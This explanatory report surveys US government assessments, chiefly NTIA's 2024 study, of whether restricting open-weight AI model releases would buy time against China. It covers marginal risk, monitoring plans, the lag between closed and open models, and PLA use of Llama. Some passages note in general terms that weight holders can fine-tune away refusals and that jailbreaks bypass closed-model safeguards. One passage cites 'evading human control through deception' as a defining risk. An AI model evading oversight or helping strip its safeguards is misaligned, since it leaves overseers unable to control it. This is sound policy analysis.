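# US government assessments of whether restricting open-weight AI models would buy time against rivals

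## What withholding model weights can delay, and who in Washington decides

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others post them online for anyone to download. Since 2023 the US government has been considering whether to stop American developers from posting the weights of their most capable models. Supporters of a restriction fear that published models will help hostile states, criminals or terrorists build weapons or break into computers. Opponents answer that Chinese developers publish comparable models, so an American restriction would delay very little and would leave Chinese developers to dominate open-weight AI. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much later a dangerous ability would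 become freely available if an American company withheld its model's weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, described several intermediate arrangements in its 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages, or attach a license that forbids certain uses, though such licenses are hard to enforce. It can also publish a basic model but keep the product it builds on that model closed.

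### What changes when the weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, other people can customize it in ways its developer never planned. They can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or merge it with other models. These changes take far less computing power and skill than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow.

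Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusal away and share the altered copy. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, either with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks) or by fine-tuning through the developer's own service. But the developer of a closed model sees what users send and can respond. NTIA found that the same countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

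A developer cannot take back a model once it has been published. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can go on sharing it. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. NTIA added that large, heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, whose operators could be served with a legal order. A government could therefore make a very large published model harder to use at scale, but it could not remove every copy. For that reason, NTIA thought a restriction would work best on models that have not yet been released.

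People can also run a published model on their own machines. Hospitals and banks value this because their confidential data stays on their own systems, but it also prevents the developer from seeing misuse.

### Time bought

Withholding a model buys time from the date its developer would have published it until the date someone else publishes a comparable one. If the comparable model comes first, withholding buys no time.

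In a hypothetical case, a closed American model becomes able on January 1 to find and exploit flaws in industrial control software without human help. A second American company plans to publish an open-weight model with the same ability on July 1, but the government stops it. If a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent model on October 1, the restriction has delayed public access to the ability by three months. There would be no delay if the Chinese developer had published on June 1, because by July anyone who wanted the ability could already download it.

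In the first version of the story, the Chinese model trails the closed American one by nine months. The model that the government stops is already six months behind the leader, so stopping it could gain only the remaining three. The capability lag equals the time bought only when the withheld model is the leading one and its developer would have published it on the day it was ready. A measured lag, such as those government testers now report for Chinese models, is therefore closer to an upper limit on the time bought than to an estimate of it.

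The dates are also less certain than the arithmetic makes them seem. October 1 has to be when the Chinese model appears with the restriction in place. If the Chinese developer had planned to build on the American weights, withholding them slows its work, and the date might slip to December. If it was instead relying on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a closed model's public service may give it most of what it needs, and withholding the weights will slow it very little.

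"Comparable" also has to be defined for each ability. The Chinese model might match the American one at attacking software in October but at laboratory biology only a year later, so the same restriction can delay the first ability by three months and the second by more than a year.

### Whom the delay holds up

A restriction might be meant to keep an ability from a rival state, keep it from criminals and terrorists, or give defenders time to prepare. People often combine these aims in one argument, but they involve different timescales.

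The delay to a rival state ends when its own developers finish training their model, since its government need not wait for them to publish it. If the Chinese company in the example had a working model on August 1, the restriction delayed the Chinese state by one month, not three. Spies might shorten even that delay by stealing the weights. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), addressed this risk by requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights against theft.

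Most criminals and terrorists cannot train such models. They depend on what others publish, or on jailbreaking a closed service, and the publisher's nationality makes no difference to them. If the Chinese company finishes its model in August and keeps the weights private, the restriction stops working against the Chinese state after a month but keeps working against terrorist groups until someone publishes such a model.

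NTIA thought that in the near term, open weights might add most to cyber attackers' abilities in phishing and similar deception. Last year's published models may already be good enough for that. If so, withholding a better model would not delay fraud, even if it denied a foreign laboratory a useful base to build on.

A delay helps defenders only if they use it to prepare, and preparation can be slow. Executive Order 14110, for example, set deadlines for a plan to have companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The White House science office had 180 days to write a screening framework, and agencies that fund biology had another 180 days to require their grant recipients to buy from companies that follow it. Those deadlines add up to almost a year, and a three-month delay would cover about a quarter of that. The same delay would be more than enough for a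 software flaw that engineers can patch in two weeks.

Withholding weights could give defenders more time but also leave them with fewer tools, because they use open models too. NTIA's example was Security-BERT, a model for detecting cyber threats that its developers fine-tuned from an open one. Companies can also use open models to examine sensitive data without sharing it with anyone else.

### Who can act

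No federal agency has a standing power to license the publication of AI models. Several have a part of the question.

NTIA advises the president. It can gather evidence, hold consultations and recommend a policy, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and comes closest to having a veto. It can require a company to get a license before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. Posting a file on the open internet makes it available in every country, so an export rule could in principle cover publication. But the rule BIS wrote on model weights in January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models and exempted published ones.

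The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include measuring the abilities of American and adversary systems, looking for backdoors in foreign ones, and making voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, it added three companies to its program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). It has also published evaluations of open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAISI can tell the rest of the government how far behind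 a Chinese model is, but it cannot block a model's release.

The longer name in the title of NIST's page is recent. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The center became CAISSI, though it published most of its evaluations of Chinese models as CAISI.

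A president can order agencies to study, test or negotiate, but needs authority from an existing law to compel a company. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to make developers report to the government. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), relies on consent. It seeks 30 days of government access to certain models before release, and Tom's Hardware noted a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force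 began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents.

Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that requires a license to publish some models, bans their release, or forbids agencies to interfere. Such a law would stay in force under a new president, who could cancel an executive order on the first day in office. Congressional committees can also investigate and publish nonbinding findings.

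### How the question became official

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The White House gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

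The order's reporting requirements initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Section 4.6 dealt with published weights but imposed no restrictions. It required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to seek public comment and then report to the president on the risks, benefits and policy options.

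In a Federal Register notice of February 26, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA asked for public comment by March 27. Several of its questions bear directly on how much time restrictions could buy. NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate how long after a closed model is deployed an open model of similar performance would appear, and what would lengthen or shorten that gap. It asked how state and non-state actors might misuse published weights, and how those risks compared with the risks from closed models and from other software and information. It asked whether there was any way to regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. It also asked what role the government should play in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights.

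It included no direct question about how long an American restriction would remain effective if foreign developers kept publishing model weights. The closest questions were about differences in access between jurisdictions and which countries the United States should work with.

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It judged published weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that posed by closed models, other technology and already published models. It recommended monitoring for now instead of restriction.

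Trump revoked the order six months later, on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He also told two of his policy councils to review whatever agencies had done under it and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as they saw fit. The revocation removed the basis for the developers' reporting duties and for any obligation agencies had to follow NTIA's monitoring plan, though NTIA's report remained the government's fullest study of open weights. Later that month Trump signed another order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on January 31. It declared a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" and gave White House officials 180 days to write an action plan.

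## The 2024 Commerce report: the marginal-risk test and the choice to monitor

NTIA published its report on July 30, 2024, four months after the comment period closed. Besides collecting the 332 comments, its staff held two public events with policy and technology experts and consulted the State Department, as Biden's order required. NTIA based its findings largely on these sources, reviewing other people's arguments and research without running tests of its own.

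The report covers public safety, geopolitics, harms to society such as fake intimate images, and effects on competition and research. It mostly leaves out small models because the definition in Biden's order required "tens of billions" of parameters (roughly, weights), and NTIA put the cutoff at 10 billion.

NTIA called the size requirement a limitation of its own report, because many capable open-weight models were too small to meet it. Within six months of the order, Meta released Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the company's older 70-billion-parameter model on a number of benchmarks. With only 8 billion parameters, it did not meet the size requirement that the older model had met. Some biological models were also too small. Evo, which works with DNA, RNA and proteins, seemed to NTIA to fit most of the definition but has only about 7 billion parameters, and some biological design tools have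 a few hundred million.

NTIA suggested that a future definition should also consider training data, computing power, the number of users and measured performance on particular tasks. In a note to the report's last main chapter, *Recommendations*, it pointed out that if progress in training makes small models dangerous, the government has a reason to cover more of them. But if a very large number of people can train such models, nobody can enforce a rule that covers them all.

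### Three comparisons

NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models rather than whether they could do harm. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater than it would be if the weights stayed private, greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from weights that anyone can already download. Commenters generally agreed with this approach.

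An invented example shows how the conditions work together. Testers give a moderately skilled attacker 100 computer networks to break into. With free hacking tools, the attacker gets into 20. With the best model already online, the attacker gets into 50. With a new American model that runs only on its developer's service, the attacker gets into 45 before the developer notices and closes the account. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the attacker can strip out the safeguards, work unobserved and get into 70.

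Publication then adds 25 networks compared with keeping the model closed, 50 compared with free tools, and 20 compared with models already online. It meets all three conditions, and a restriction could prevent at most 20. Suppose that a week before the American release, a Chinese developer publishes a model good enough for 68 networks. The first two differences stay the same, but the third falls from 20 to 2. The case for withholding the American model almost disappears, even though the model is just as dangerous.

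The example follows from NTIA's wording, although NTIA gave no such formula. The third condition refers to weights that "have already been widely released" and makes no exception for foreign ones. NTIA said this condition mattered most for policies that restrict publication. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to keep track of what Chinese developers have released, and the result can change within a week.

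Always measuring from the latest release has a weakness. If each new model gets the attacker into five more networks than the last, no single release looks like a reason to intervene, even though ten releases add 50. NTIA partly recognized this problem, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also wrote of assessing a future "set" of models, so an agency could compare a whole series of expected releases with what is online today. That comparison would be less useful because developers outside the United States also release models.

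NTIA applied the same comparisons to benefits. When a Chinese release reduces the added risk of an American model, it also reduces some of the model's added benefit, because a hospital that can already download a good model gains less from a second one.

When NTIA applied the test to cyberattacks, it could not reach a firm answer. It thought the added risk probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and many attackers might keep using methods that already worked.

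### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA compared three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights, monitor models and prepare to act, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

A restriction could be a ban, an export control or a license requirement for firms that receive the weights. The government could also require developers to widen access in stages while watching for harm. The main argument for restrictions was that they would make it harder for malicious people to adapt a dangerous model, such as one trained on biological data. They might also keep "countries of concern", the government's term for strategic adversaries such as China, from building on American models.

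NTIA gave more space to the arguments against restricting publication. Researchers outside the big companies need weights to study how models work and how to make them safer. The notes to *Policy Approaches*, NTIA's chapter on these options, quote the research group EleutherAI on this point. They also quote Databricks, which had published an open model, as saying that the biggest risks it saw were those a prohibition would create. NTIA added that investment and talented people might move to countries with looser rules, leaving the United States with less control over how weights spread. A rule based on size or a benchmark could also miss real harms, since people already make child abuse imagery with models far below 10 billion parameters. And if other capable countries did not restrict publication too, the risks would persist "regardless of U.S. policy".

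Several commenters, including Mozilla, argued that the First Amendment may protect the publication of weights, because some courts have treated source code as expression. NTIA also cited an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denied that there is a general First Amendment right to publish weights. NTIA did not settle the question, but it expected fewer legal challenges to a restriction based on what a model does, such as a demonstrated ability to evade human control.

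Under monitoring, publishing model weights would stay legal while the government hired staff and learned which models were dangerous. The government could then act against a specific risk and leave other models alone. But monitoring would be expensive, because officials would need information about both closed and open models, secure places to store it, and experts in fields from biology to law. Companies would have to supply some of that information, which would burden small firms most and might expose trade secrets. NTIA admitted that a badly run program could cost a lot without reducing the risks much. Foreign rivals could also keep building on American models in the meantime.

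Under the last option, the government could either stay out of the way, as it had with many new technologies, or support open models through subsidies and purchasing rules. Either approach would put the least regulatory burden on developers. Small businesses would benefit, as would academics, who had lost ground to private companies in AI research. But the government would learn less about emerging dangers and have fewer means to deal with them. If someone published a model that created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone could use it, "from foreign nations to amateur technologists".

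### A finding about missing evidence

NTIA recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". It also thought a ban would make the missing evidence harder to collect, because researchers would have fewer models to study.

NTIA found that nobody could yet show whether the added risks of open models were larger than their added benefits. It favored subsidies for open models but had not found them safe. The publicity was more favorable to open models than this finding. In its press release, NTIA (2024) announced that it "supports open models", and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness". PBS News' headline, *White House says no need to restrict open source AI for now*, was closer to the finding.

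The evidence was uncertain, and NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. It said that limits on access should require "significant evidence of risk". It also said that the government should consider stepping in once marginal risks "substantially" outweighed marginal benefits, but did not say how large the difference had to be.

### How monitoring was supposed to work

The plan was a cycle of collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds set in advance, and acting when a risk crossed one.

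To collect evidence, the government would do its own research, pay for outside research, and encourage or sometimes require audits of AI models. It would also decide which open-weight models needed testing before release, and publish the results as far as possible. For each danger, officials would choose one or more indicators to watch. These would include technical indicators, such as how well an AI agent can operate other software, and social ones, such as how many people use a system or how easily someone can buy the materials for a weapon.

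Each indicator would have a threshold and a list of possible responses. For the danger in the example above, the indicator might be the number of test networks that an attacker with little training can enter. An agency might set the threshold at 60 and decide beforehand how it would respond if a model reached it. NTIA worked through only one case, a table for weapons, which it said was meant to illustrate the process, not to propose actual thresholds.

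Officials would also track what NTIA called the policymaking runway, the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it.

Crossing a threshold would not automatically lead to a ban on publishing weights. The government might allow access only through a hosted service, or require websites that distribute models not to host certain weights. It might also leave the model unrestricted and reduce the risk elsewhere, with better filters for fraudulent email or controls on dangerous materials. NTIA thought that measures outside the model would often be the most effective.

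NTIA stated that the government lacked the capacity to "monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks", so much of its recommendation was to build that capacity. But NTIA assigned most of the work to "the federal government" in general, and its recommendations contain no budget or deadline.

### Learning of a danger too late

If the government waits for evidence before restricting models, the evidence may come too late to act on. Most research on what models can do uses models that are already public, so when researchers discover a serious danger in one, the people they are worried about may already have a copy. NTIA conceded in the report that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released".

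The report recommended monitoring closed models, including through audits, because NTIA expected open-weight models to match the abilities of the leading closed ones "within months or years". NTIA called closed models a leading indicator, since testing them could give early warning of what open-weight models would later be able to do. In the earlier example of industrial control software, a government test of the closed model in January would have given officials six months to decide whether to stop the July release.

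The warning helps only if officials can act before open-weight models catch up. Caleb Withers, an analyst at the think tank Center for a New American Security, argued in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that rising costs and greater secrecy could widen the gap between leading models and comparable open ones and give officials more time.

Even a wide gap between closed and open models would not always give officials time to prepare. A specialized biology model might be published with an ability that no closed model had before it, so officials would have no earlier model to test. Government testers also need access to closed models, preferably with the safeguards switched off, because people who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. And a test of ability leaves out much of what determines the harm, such as how many people would misuse the model and how well defenders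 would respond. NTIA acknowledged that marginal risk would be extremely difficult to measure even if it could predict a model's performance perfectly.

### What happened to the plan

The advice against immediate restrictions had support in both parties, though the monitoring plan fared less well. When the report came out, PBS News noted that JD Vance, then Trump's running mate, had already voiced strong support for open-source AI.

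The government lost its main source of compulsory information first, when Trump revoked Biden's order. Developers' reports to the government had included the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. NTIA had counted these reports among the first steps toward better evidence. Since the revocation, the testing program has depended on companies' consent.

NTIA had expected the AI Safety Institute to examine leading models, including closed ones, before and after release, and the institute kept that work when it became CAISI. However, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) narrowed its focus to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NTIA had wanted the government to track unlikely risks and social harms, including racial bias. CAISI also gained the job of assessing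 adversaries' models, which NTIA's plan had not set out as a separate task.

The three companies that joined the program in May 2026 agreed to tests in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW reported that their agreements built on earlier ones, renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that a group overseen by CAISI would do the testing, drawing on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. NTIA had asked for this kind of cooperation between agencies. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST also introduced the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This partly meets NTIA's recommendation for government benchmarks.

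The center is still weak. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as "tiny" and without a permanent leader. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been told to also report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

NTIA's hope that the results would be public has fared worst. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI security-test deal* reported that the department had taken down its page about the May agreements. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. Senator Budd wrote to two White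 House officials about these reports, noting that the order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI's site does carry an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released two weeks after the order, but by November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

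Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government is using thresholds at all. The White House finished a framework for testing new models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration. The administration then declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

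NTIA had also wanted pre-release tests for some open-weight models. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reported that the new framework left out American open-weight models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include the powerful ones.

Nothing appears to have replaced the last step of NTIA's cycle, acting on the evidence, because Trump's June order relies on developers' consent. However, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advised clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

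## The 2024 Commerce report on rivals and the time restraint could buy

In 2024 the Commerce Department saw China and other countries of concern mainly as users of American weights. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, the report's chapter on rivals and allies, rests on the premise that many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models made in other nations. NTIA took this premise from Stanford's 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. If the premise was right, a Chinese company could often get a better model by downloading one from Meta than by training its own.

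NTIA knew that rivals published models too, but it treated those models as products that other countries might adopt. It did not analyze how a Chinese release would affect an American restriction. It came closest elsewhere in the report, where it warned that the risks would persist if other capable countries kept publishing models.

### What a rival gains from American weights

The most obvious gain is the money saved on training. A developer that starts from a free American model can spend its training budget on improving and marketing its products. A government that would have subsidized the training can fund education or other technologies instead.

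Developers can also learn how to build a model from a published one. The Center for a New American Security told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had trained their own models using the architecture (the internal design) and training process of Meta's Llama models, and that these performed about as well as Llama. The laboratories mostly took Meta's method. A company can reveal its method in a technical paper while keeping the weights private, so withholding weights would only partly prevent this kind of learning.

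NTIA also feared that published weights would let rivals get around American chip controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to certain countries, partly to slow their training of models with military uses. Suppose training a leading model takes 10,000 chips for three months, and adapting it to a military task takes 100 chips for a week. A laboratory limited by the controls to 1,000 chips would need two and a half years to train the model but less than a day to adapt it. If an American company publishes the weights, the laboratory can skip the training. The controls would still have some effect, because the laboratory would be short of chips for running the model on a large scale or training a successor.

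Armed forces and spy agencies also have reason to like open-weight models because they can run them cheaply on their own machines, even where network connections are poor. NTIA listed possible uses that included target recognition, combat simulation, signal jamming and drone swarms. The American developer would not know about any of these uses. By contrast, OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt hacking groups linked to foreign states that were using its closed models, and that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. NTIA also noted that the hackers had chosen closed models although open ones were available, so keeping weights private does not stop adversaries from using a model.

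NTIA did not know how large any of these gains were. It called the added risk to military and intelligence research "unknown", and said the same of how much American models were helping countries of concern.

### For and against national restraint

The argument for restraint is that if American companies stopped publishing their best models, rivals would lose a free starting point and some of the technical lessons that come with it. They would have to use their own money and scarce chips to reach the same level.

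NTIA weighed this benefit against the possible loss of talent and investment to countries with looser rules, which could also strengthen competitors. It expected narrow restrictions to drive away less talent and investment than broad ones.

Allies might also turn to rivals' models if the United States restricted its own. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively support open models. It also thought that developing countries with access to American open models might use models from countries of concern less, "if at all". An op-ed in The Hill later warned that restrictions would end up "leaving a vacuum for Chinese AI labs to fill".

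Many developers did turn to Chinese models. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that Alibaba's Qwen family passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026. Its study with OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, found that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of use in some weeks of 2025. The firm invests in AI companies, and the 30% is probably more representative of OpenRouter's customers than of developers worldwide. Still, the shift is real, and it happened while American companies were free to publish whatever they liked, so avoiding restrictions was not enough to keep other countries on American models. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) therefore call for active support, including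 incentives for companies to use permissive licenses.

Restraint could give the United States more influence over international standards. NTIA thought that governments looking for AI rules would tend to copy existing ones, so stricter countries might shape the standards and the United States would be at a disadvantage because it had few rules to offer. But strict countries would also have to block websites in permissive ones, because otherwise their citizens could download the forbidden models. NTIA was describing other countries, but the same applies to an American ban meant to keep dangerous models from criminals at home, which would do little unless the government also blocked foreign download sites.

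NTIA counted the savings from free American models as both a risk and a benefit. It feared that rivals would be spared the expense of building their own models, but it also hoped that foreign states with access to free American models "may not want to invest the time, money, and energy" in an industry of their own. Both could be true of China, where free weights might help companies now but make them less eager to develop the skills they would need to overtake American companies later.

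NTIA concluded that restrictions would depend "in significant part on international alignment", and urged the government to make cooperation a priority. It had friendly partners in mind, though, and an agreement among them would not stop a Chinese release. The think tank RAND had advised that anyone trying to control open models should consider which foreign actors could re-create them, but NTIA's report includes that advice only in an endnote.

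### The policymaking runway

The policymaking runway is the lag between leading closed models and open-weight ones. In the earlier example of industrial control software, the runway lasts six months, from January 1, when the closed model gains the ability, to the planned open release on July 1.

Officials can do much less after July 1, because by then people have copies of the model and some have built it into other models. This is why NTIA thought a restriction would work best while no open-weight model yet had the ability.

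A long runway gives officials time to decide, but its length does not show how much time a restriction would buy. NTIA's definition counts the first open-weight model from any country, so if officials stop the July release and a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent on October 1, the runway grows from six months to nine and the restriction buys three months. To judge a restriction by the runway, officials would have to estimate it twice, once with the American release and once without.

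NTIA recommended that the government measure how long open models take to match closed ones, but did not measure this itself. The report's overview, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, says only that open models would probably catch up "within months or years".

The comments Commerce had received disagreed on how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half from benchmark scores, while Unlearn.AI thought open models took six months to a year to match OpenAI's. Stability AI, which publishes open models, believed the gap was closing. By its count, an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Meta's Llama 2 took only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta and EleutherAI doubted that anyone could give a reliable general estimate, in EleutherAI's case because open models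 depend on a handful of backers who might withdraw their money at any time. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggested asking developers about their release plans, though it noted that they might not answer. The research group Epoch AI later put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*.

The dates in Stability AI's comment also allow an estimate of how much time a restriction could have bought. Meta published Llama 2 about eight months after GPT-3.5 came out, and at about ten months the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had an open model, Falcon-180B, that surpassed GPT-3.5. If the US government had stopped Meta from publishing Llama 2, it would have delayed open models of that ability by roughly two months, assuming that Falcon's developers did not need Llama 2. NTIA cited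 these figures in an endnote as evidence of the lag between closed and open models, but did not draw this conclusion about restrictions.

NTIA delivered its report nine months after Biden's order. If the government has six months to a year to act, a study that long would use up most or all of that time before anyone had made a decision.

### Replacement and acceleration

A restriction stops buying time once a rival publishes a model as good as the one an American company is withholding. This is the replacement effect. The acceleration effect is the help that American weights give the rival in building its own models. Withholding the weights removes that help, so the rival's model may arrive later. NTIA described the replacement effect in its arguments against restriction and the acceleration effect in its chapter on geopolitics, but it never combined them in one estimate.

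They can be combined with simple arithmetic:

time bought = (forecast date of the rival's model + slowdown) − date of the planned American release

If the result is negative, restriction buys no time. The forecast assumes the rival keeps its past pace, which it achieved while American weights were available. The slowdown is the extra time the rival needs without those weights.

In the running example, if the Chinese developer trains everything itself, the slowdown is zero and the restriction buys three months. If losing the American weights delays the developer by two months, the restriction buys five. The slowdown could also be negative. If the Chinese government responded by paying for more domestic training and the model arrived on September 1, the restriction would buy only two months.

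The acceleration effect can also extend beyond the withheld model. Suppose the Chinese developer would have used the American weights to build a better model than either country has now and publish it next April. Without those weights, it would not finish until June. The restriction would then delay an ability that no American company planned to publish. An official who considered only replacement would miss this benefit.

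Both effects depend on how far the rival's own models are behind the American open ones. Restraint can buy a lot of time when they are far behind, because the rival would need a long time to build an equal model and American weights would be a valuable starting point. A rival that has caught up can replace a withheld model almost at once, and it gains little from American weights because its own are as good. If American open models were well ahead in 2024, as NTIA assumed, that was a relatively good time for restraint to work. NTIA decided against restraint because it lacked evidence of marginal risk. The argument that China would publish anyway was weaker then than it is now.

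Several kinds of evidence would help show which effect is larger:

- **Origins of Chinese models.** If the best ones start from American weights, the acceleration effect is probably large. If their developers trained them from scratch, it is probably small, though they may still have learned from American designs.
- **Cost of the starting point.** A laboratory could measure how much time and computing power it takes to reach a given level from the best American open-weight model, and again from the best Chinese one. The difference is roughly what the American weights are worth.
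- **Pace after American releases weaken.** If Chinese progress slows when American companies publish less, or publish worse models, Chinese developers were relying on them.
- **Matching dates.** For each dangerous ability, testers could record when the first American and the first Chinese open-weight model reached it. A short interval means quick replacement.

A rough version of the third test has already happened. Centre for Future Generations noted that Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations while DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model, was closing the gap with the leaders. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models had made "stunning progress in recent months", and that the AI Index, the source of NTIA's premise two years earlier, now put the difference between the United States and China at a few percent. Chinese developers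 evidently did not need a strong new Llama to keep improving, so replacement now looks like the larger effect for general ability. The test is rough because Chinese developers may have been getting help from closed American models through distillation. It is also weak evidence about narrow fields such as biology, where a single American model might still be far ahead.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

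NTIA wrote in July 2024 that some foreign actors were already experimenting with military uses of AI. A clear example became widely known that November, when Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, described a June paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

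The researchers had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama for military questions and dialogue to create ChatBIT. They meant it to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulated training and command. They reported that it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or whether ChatBIT was in service.

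Pomfret and Pang found other cases. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a company the United States has linked to the PLA, described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described Llama helping police process large amounts of data and make decisions.

Meta's license forbids military use and espionage. The company called any use by the PLA "unauthorized", but it had few ways to enforce its terms on a model that anyone could download. NTIA's concern that developers could not see or stop such uses was therefore well founded.

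It is less clear how much the PLA gained. ChatBIT's developers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most such models. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* reports that Meta also dismissed the role of one outdated American model as irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the policy writer Dean Ball also called the use "deeply pedestrian" in *On Civilizational Triumph*, and criticized both Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, for exaggerating its importance.

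Sunny Cheung of Jamestown had told Pomfret and Pang that the papers were the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. That is compatible with Ball's view. The papers are good evidence that military researchers wanted and used American weights, but weak evidence that the weights sped up their work, since the papers do not show what the same people would have built with another model. William Hannas, lead analyst at CSET, doubted that the United States could keep China out of the "cookie jar" anyway, because the two countries' best scientists work together so much.

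### The Gladstone report's opposite advice

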